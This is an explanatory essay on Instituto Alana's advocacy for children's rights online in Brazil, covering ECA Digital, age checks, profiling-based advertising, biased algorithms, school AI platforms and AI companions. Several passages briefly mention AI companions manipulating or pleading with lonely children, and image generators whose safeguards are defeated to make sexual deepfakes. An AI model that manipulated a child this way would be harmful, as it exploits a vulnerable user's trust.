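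The list helps to explain why she considers parental controls insufficient. A parent can block an app or set a time limit, but cannot change a recommendation system or a company's terms for using data. Many parents also don't know how to use the controls that exist. In a Datafolha poll of more than 2,000 people, commissioned by Instituto Alana in August 2024, only 38% of families knew how to use them to keep content suitable for a child's age. The result calls for some caution because a campaigning organisation paid for the poll, but a question about practical knowledge is harder to slant than one about whether companies do enough.

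Henriques also argued on the podcast that inequality makes the harm worse. Hartung had made the same argument in January 2025, after Meta loosened its content moderation. He told Ferreira (2025), in *Internet virou campo minado para crianças e jovens, diz especialista*, that Black children, children from poor outskirts and girls suffer more violence online because the internet adds to the vulnerabilities they already have offline. Mobile pricing may contribute. In 2025, 67% of mobile plans in Latin America let customers use certain apps, most often WhatsApp, Facebook and Instagram, without using up their data allowance. A family that cannot afford more data has little choice but to stay on those services, whatever their design.

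Alana prefers to protect children on the internet rather than from it, according to the Brazilian federal government's report on the consultation for its guide to children's screen use. The preface that Henriques signed likewise calls for an internet where children can direct their own lives and feel free to be themselves. Some campaigners would rather keep children off social media altogether, including the American psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who recommends restricting it before sixteen. Brazil's law fits Alana's position better than a ban would, because children below the advisory age ratings of the most popular networks (fourteen, sixteen or eighteen) may still join with a linked account.

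### Objections to the law

Critics of the bill recommended "age estimation" for age checks in a document that Agência Pública (2025) published with its reporting on lobbying by technology companies. Age estimation usually means inferring a person's age from their face or behaviour. Users don't have to show an identity document, but the method produces errors near the age limit and still needs personal data. The final law reserves the strictest checks for prohibited content and products. It also requires operating systems and app stores to check a user's age and pass the result to apps, so that each app need not collect documents separately. This reduces the number of copies of sensitive data, but it gives the job to some of the companies whose power Alana criticises, and it affects adults too.

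The critics also complained that the bill imposed the same obligations on social networks, search engines and video platforms despite their different risks. They thought it conflicted with Brazil's age ratings, which inform families about existing content rather than deciding in advance who may see it. The official guide partly addresses both objections. It keeps ratings as information, treats age checks as a separate tool, and says that app stores may block a download or ask for a parent's permission depending on the risk.

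The law also poses a risk to free expression, because a company that fears a penalty has a reason to delete lawful posts when somebody complains. For violations outside the most serious crimes, the law limits this risk by giving priority to notices from victims and their representatives, prosecutors, police and recognised national children's rights organisations. The government also says that the new centre only receives reports and does not monitor what people do online. This addresses concerns about surveillance but does less to prevent excessive deletion, since the platforms make the first decision.

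The critics argued that the bill failed to distinguish adolescents from children, so rigid parental controls could isolate older teenagers and cut them off from information. Brazilian law recognises "progressive autonomy", the idea that young people should make more of their own decisions as they mature. The linked-account rule now stops at sixteen, which meets the objection for the oldest group. Alana has defended young people's control over their own information in a submission to the UN's privacy rapporteur, written with the research centre InternetLab, which also covered adolescents' sexual and reproductive rights. But a fifteen-year-old seeking help with violence at home may have to use an account linked to the parent responsible for it. A best-interests analysis would put that teenager's privacy and access to help ahead of supervision, but a general rule on linked accounts cannot easily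 accommodate that exception.

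## Children's rights applied to artificial intelligence

In 2021, while writing her doctoral thesis, Henriques published three articles on children and artificial intelligence. She wrote the one on advertising alone, the one on algorithmic discrimination with Inês Vitorino Sampaio of the Federal University of Ceará, and the one on education with her Alana colleague Pedro Hartung. ChatGPT became popular only the following year, so the articles deal mostly with systems that sort people, predict what they will do or decide what to show them.

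### Advertising built on profiles

Henriques had previously limited her case against advertising to children up to the age of twelve, because teenagers generally know what an advertisement is and what it is for. Henriques (2021) argued in *Inteligência artificial e publicidade dirigida a crianças e adolescentes* that this knowledge does not protect them against profiling. A company records a teenager's habits and wishes, a machine-learning system turns the record into a profile, and the advertiser picks a message to suit it. The teenager may recognise the advertisement without knowing which habit or worry prompted it. Henriques concluded that Brazilian law already prohibited behavioural advertising to anyone under eighteen.

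For adolescents, Henriques relied on a different part of the Consumer Defence Code, Article 39, which forbids suppliers to exploit a consumer's weakness or ignorance, taking age into account, to push a product. But adults don't know exactly how companies profile them either, so a ban based on ignorance alone would cover all behavioural advertising. Henriques distinguished adolescents from adults by their unfinished development, and cited the American Academy of Pediatrics, which recommends banning data-driven advertising to under-eighteens.

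On free speech, Henriques quoted her thesis supervisor, Marcelo Sodré, who holds that absolute priority is a binding constitutional rule that courts cannot weigh against other rights. Hartung treats it as both a rule and a principle. As a fallback, Henriques argued that restrictions on advertising would pass an ordinary proportionality test.

Her main examples were two talking dolls. Cayla connected to the internet through an app. According to a complaint by children's and consumer groups, it was programmed to name a favourite Disney film and say it wanted to visit Disney's Epcot park. Germany's network regulator banned the doll as an illegal spying device, not because of the advertising. Hello Barbie used speech recognition and learned from its conversations with children. Its maker, Mattel, said it would never use these conversations for advertising, but Henriques noted that the company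 offered little proof. Mattel also let parents listen to, share or delete the recordings, which she thought ignored the child's own right to privacy. Her objection poses a problem for data protection law, which relies heavily on parents to consent on a child's behalf.

Henriques feared a toy that would use a child's trust to deliver advertisements chosen for that child. Neither doll is quite an example of this, since Cayla's alleged promotional lines were scripted in advance and Mattel denied using Hello Barbie's data for such advertising. The examples still make the risk plausible, because one company could combine the two techniques. ECA Digital has since banned profiling minors for commercial advertising, so for digital services her conclusion no longer depends on how a judge reads Article 39.

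### Biased decisions about children

Institutions can also use profiles to decide how to treat a child. In *Discriminação Algorítmica e Inclusão em Sistemas de Inteligência Artificial*, Henriques and Sampaio (2021) examined systems that learn from records of past decisions and so may repeat the prejudices in those decisions. They saw little controversy in using AI to help a person decide, but considered letting a machine make the decision one of the technology's greatest risks.

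The British government did something similar during the pandemic, when it cancelled national exams and used an algorithm to grade students. The algorithm gave weight to each school's collective record, so it marked down excellent students at low-performing schools and favoured students at private schools. Although a school's poor record may be accurate, using it to grade the school's best student can be unfair. Henriques and Sampaio took this point from the legal scholars Laura Mendes and Marcela Mattiuzzo, who argue that even sound statistics can discriminate when they reduce a person to a member of a group.

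Another case came from Buenos Aires, where the city used facial recognition to look for suspects. The youngest supposed offender was under four years old. That looks more like a faulty police record than a mistaken match. But in earlier tests by the US government, the algorithm had performed six times worse on children aged 10 to 16 than on adults aged 24 to 40. The city had apparently tested the system only on its adult employees' faces before buying it.

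Henriques and Sampaio argued that such errors are worse for children because they can affect education and job prospects for decades. They based their legal argument on Article 227, which requires society to keep children safe from discrimination, and on the LGPD's non-discrimination principle. They also argued that Article 14 of the LGPD bars companies from processing children's data on the basis of their own "legitimate interest", one of the law's general grounds for processing data.

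They recommended more diverse development teams, with more women and Black people, and wanted the communities that a system affects to help design, test and audit it. They also wanted developers to consult children, in language and at a pace that suits them. These proposals focus on who should take part and set no error rate at which a school or police force must stop using a system. They also leave a conflict unresolved, because making facial recognition more accurate for children may require collecting more pictures of children's faces.

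### A school platform and the eighteen recommendations

In *Children's Rights by Design in AI Development for Education*, Henriques and Hartung welcomed AI as a complement to teaching, provided it never replaced a child's exchanges with teachers and classmates. They wrote that it could adapt materials to each student, take over some of a teacher's routine tasks and remove barriers for children with disabilities. They also considered missing out on such opportunities a harm to children. Before the pandemic, only 14% of Brazil's public schools had used a virtual learning environment, and one student in five had internet access only through a mobile phone.

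Their central demand was that developers put children's rights first in any AI that affects children, even if the product is meant for adults. To make this practical, they listed eighteen recommendations that Hartung had drawn up in a paper for a Unicef working group on data governance. The recommendations would apply, for example, to the school platforms that Google and Microsoft offered in Brazil. The research project Educação Aberta had found that the platforms' terms of use allowed the companies to collect and process children's data for commercial purposes. Parents could in theory refuse, but during remote learning that could mean losing access to school, so Henriques and Hartung did not accept consent as a solution.

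Under their criteria, a data protection impact assessment would identify what information a lesson needs before any child logged in. Data minimisation might then limit the platform to a name, a class and the student's work, and the strongest privacy settings would be on by default. Further recommendations would keep advertising off the platform, stop the company from sharing the data, and require terms of use that families can understand. Children would also be able to take part without data collection and have a right to disconnect.

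A school official or an engineer could check most of that. The recommendation that "nudges" (design features that steer behaviour) serve the child's best interests is harder to check, because a reminder to finish an exercise may help one student and put needless pressure on another.

The British exam algorithm, which the paper also discusses, shows a gap in the list. A grading system could collect little data, share none of it and carry no advertising, and still mark down a bright student at a weak school. Hartung wrote the recommendations for companies' use of data, which probably explains why they cover commercial exploitation better than unfair decisions. Henriques and Hartung partly fill the gap by adding that developers must be able to explain automated decisions and must be accountable for them.

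The paper sets aside "apocalyptic" forecasts about general or superintelligent AI. In the advertising article, Henriques mentions that AI might one day surpass human intelligence but does not develop the idea. In 2021 she was writing about the systems that advertisers, schools and governments were already using.

### Chatbots, companions and sexual deepfakes

What generative AI produces can itself be dangerous. Criminals now use open-source models to turn ordinary photographs of girls into sexual abuse material, and some students do the same to classmates, according to *Impactos setoriais da Inteligência Artificial* (Campagnucci, Tavares and colleagues, 2025), a report by the research centre InternetLab. The report also cites a Common Sense Media survey in which 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had tried an AI companion, a chatbot that plays a friend or partner. Some young people have reportedly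 died by suicide after becoming attached to such characters.

The dolls Henriques discusses look like an early version of the problem with AI companions. In 2025, Mattel announced a partnership with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. A profiling system has to infer that a teenager is lonely from what she watches, but she may tell an AI companion directly. Companions therefore raise the old concern about data and a new one about what the chatbot says to her.

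Henriques was one of the experts InternetLab interviewed. Campagnucci and colleagues credit her with the point that online activity can harm children's development and health when it takes priority over meeting people and spending time in nature. This applies to video feeds at least as much as to chatbots. Her Alana colleague Rodrigo Nejm spoke more directly about AI companions, saying that children had begun to treat generative AI as a best friend, a boyfriend or girlfriend, or a tutor. Nejm and the privacy expert Ann Cavoukian also argued that companies had not designed the popular tools around children's rights.

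Henriques's postdoctoral research in Cologne suggests that AI has become a larger part of her work. Alana's concern about discrimination has moved from facial recognition to chatbots. Generative AI is already common in Brazilian schools. In a 2024 survey, 37% of students used it for school research, and 70% did in upper secondary school. Only 19% of the students who used AI had received guidance from teachers. Alana's *O algoritmo que discrimina* (2026) summarises tests that the researcher Tarcízio Silva ran for the organisation in September 2025 on the free versions of seven services, including ChatGPT, Gemini and two Brazilian models. Brazilian law requires schools to teach Afro-Brazilian and Indigenous history and culture, and Silva wanted to know whether the tools might hinder this teaching.

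Silva first asked each service for one musician from every state. At least one error appeared in 77% of the answers about musicians in general, 87.5% of those about Black musicians and all of those about Indigenous musicians. This measure is strict, since one mistake in a long list counts against the whole answer, and the first two figures are fairly close. More strikingly, when he asked for objects to show in a sixth-grade mathematics lesson, none of the 35 answers included anything from African or Indigenous culture unless he requested it. He called the experiment exploratory, and the rates may not hold for newer models. But a teacher could repeat the mathematics test in a few minutes, so it is a useful check before a school adopts a tool.

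### What Alana asked of the AI bill

Bill 2338 of 2023 would give Brazil a general law on AI, with stricter duties for riskier systems and a ban on some uses. The Senate passed it in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. Alana still described it as a bill in 2026.

Emanuella Ribeiro presented Alana's position at a Chamber hearing in July 2025. Instituto Alana wanted to keep the bill's basic structure, including its high-risk category for systems that select students or determine their academic progress. That category would cover a grading algorithm like the British one. Alana also asked for several changes:

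- The bill's principles should promise children "absolute priority", as an April 2024 draft had done.
- The rules on clear, age-appropriate language should cover every system that affects vulnerable groups, and not just those intended for them.
- Companies should have to assess a system's risk before releasing it, which the Senate's text leaves optional.
- Risk management should specifically consider whether children are likely to use a system or feel its effects.
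- Developers of generative AI should have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to children's rights before a commercial release. Senators had removed this duty during the floor debate.
- Companies should give children in Brazil the most protective standard they apply in any country.

Alana also proposed a change on sexual deepfakes. The Senate's text bans AI systems made "with the purpose" of enabling child sexual abuse material. The maker of an app that undresses people in photographs could claim a different purpose, so Alana wanted to delete those words and ban any system that makes such material possible. This would close the loophole, but read literally, it could also ban a general image generator whose safeguards someone defeats. A duty to take effective precautions would be easier to apply to general-purpose models.

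The demand for the most protective standard could also conflict with Alana's preference for safer services over bans. If one country barred younger teenagers from chatbots, a regulator might count that as the highest protection and require it in Brazil.

### Decree 12.880

While the bill was pending, the government regulated part of the field through Decree 12.880 of 2026, which implements ECA Digital. According to Alana, the decree requires generative AI services to make clear that an interaction is synthetic, assess the risks of their algorithms, and adopt safeguards against manipulating behaviour or harming children's development. The second and third requirements resemble the duty that senators had cut from the bill. The decree gives children some of that protection sooner, but a president can change a decree without a vote in Congress.

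Disclosing that a companion chatbot is a machine is the easiest duty to meet and probably the least effective. Older children can recognize a commercial and still be swayed by it, and a lonely thirteen-year-old who knows that a companion is a machine may still depend on it. The safeguard against manipulation matters more, since it might, for example, stop a companion from pleading with a child who wants to end the conversation.

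### Objections

The case for strict rules rests on limited evidence about long-term effects. Campagnucci and colleagues acknowledge this and call for studies that follow children over time. Elora Fernandes, a researcher at KU Leuven whom they interviewed, argues for caution because people may not understand the effects for a generation or two. Her argument is more persuasive when students lose nothing through caution, as when a homework tool excludes advertisers. Students might lose a great deal if a school with too few teachers couldn't use a good AI tutor, although the evidence that such tutors help is also thin.

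*Designing for children's autonomy in the age of AI (Part I)*, from the child-centred AI research group Oxford CCAI, argues that designs meant to protect children often restrict their autonomy and hold back their development. Henriques and Hartung would accept part of this, because they have treated lost opportunities as a harm. Alana also holds that AI can benefit education if schools use it with a clear teaching purpose, sound data governance and respect for the rights of students and teachers. Those conditions are sensible, but a poor school may struggle to meet them without outside help.

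Impact assessments and audits also burden developers, and start-ups more than Google. Campagnucci and colleagues identify this as a tension that regulators have to manage. The bill's risk-based structure, which Alana supports, would reduce the burden by reserving the heaviest duties for high-risk systems, but Alana's proposal to make the initial assessment compulsory would add some of it back for everyone. Relying on developers to act voluntarily has not worked well so far. In a 2022 review of more than 180 AI systems for children, Oxford CCAI found that fewer than 5% explicitly addressed developmental needs or non-discrimination (*Call for Industry Responsibilities in Ethical Design and Upholding Child Rights*).

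Many of the innovators in that review said they found it hard to turn ethical principles into design. For example, a judge can apply "best interests" to one child after hearing the facts, but a designer has to apply it in advance to millions of children. Oxford CCAI's *Commentary published at IEEE* similarly criticises AI policies for children for setting broad goals but often giving designers little practical guidance. Hartung's eighteen recommendations are one answer, at least for data. Another is the Children & AI Design Code, which the British-based children's rights organisation 5Rights launched to mark the UN Convention's 35th anniversary. According to 5Rights Foundation's *UNCRC turns 35*, the code requires developers to bring in certain expertise, follow set processes and answer questions that help to reveal risks. This gives a design team a starting point, but two careful teams could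 still disagree about whether an AI companion should remember what a child has confided to it.
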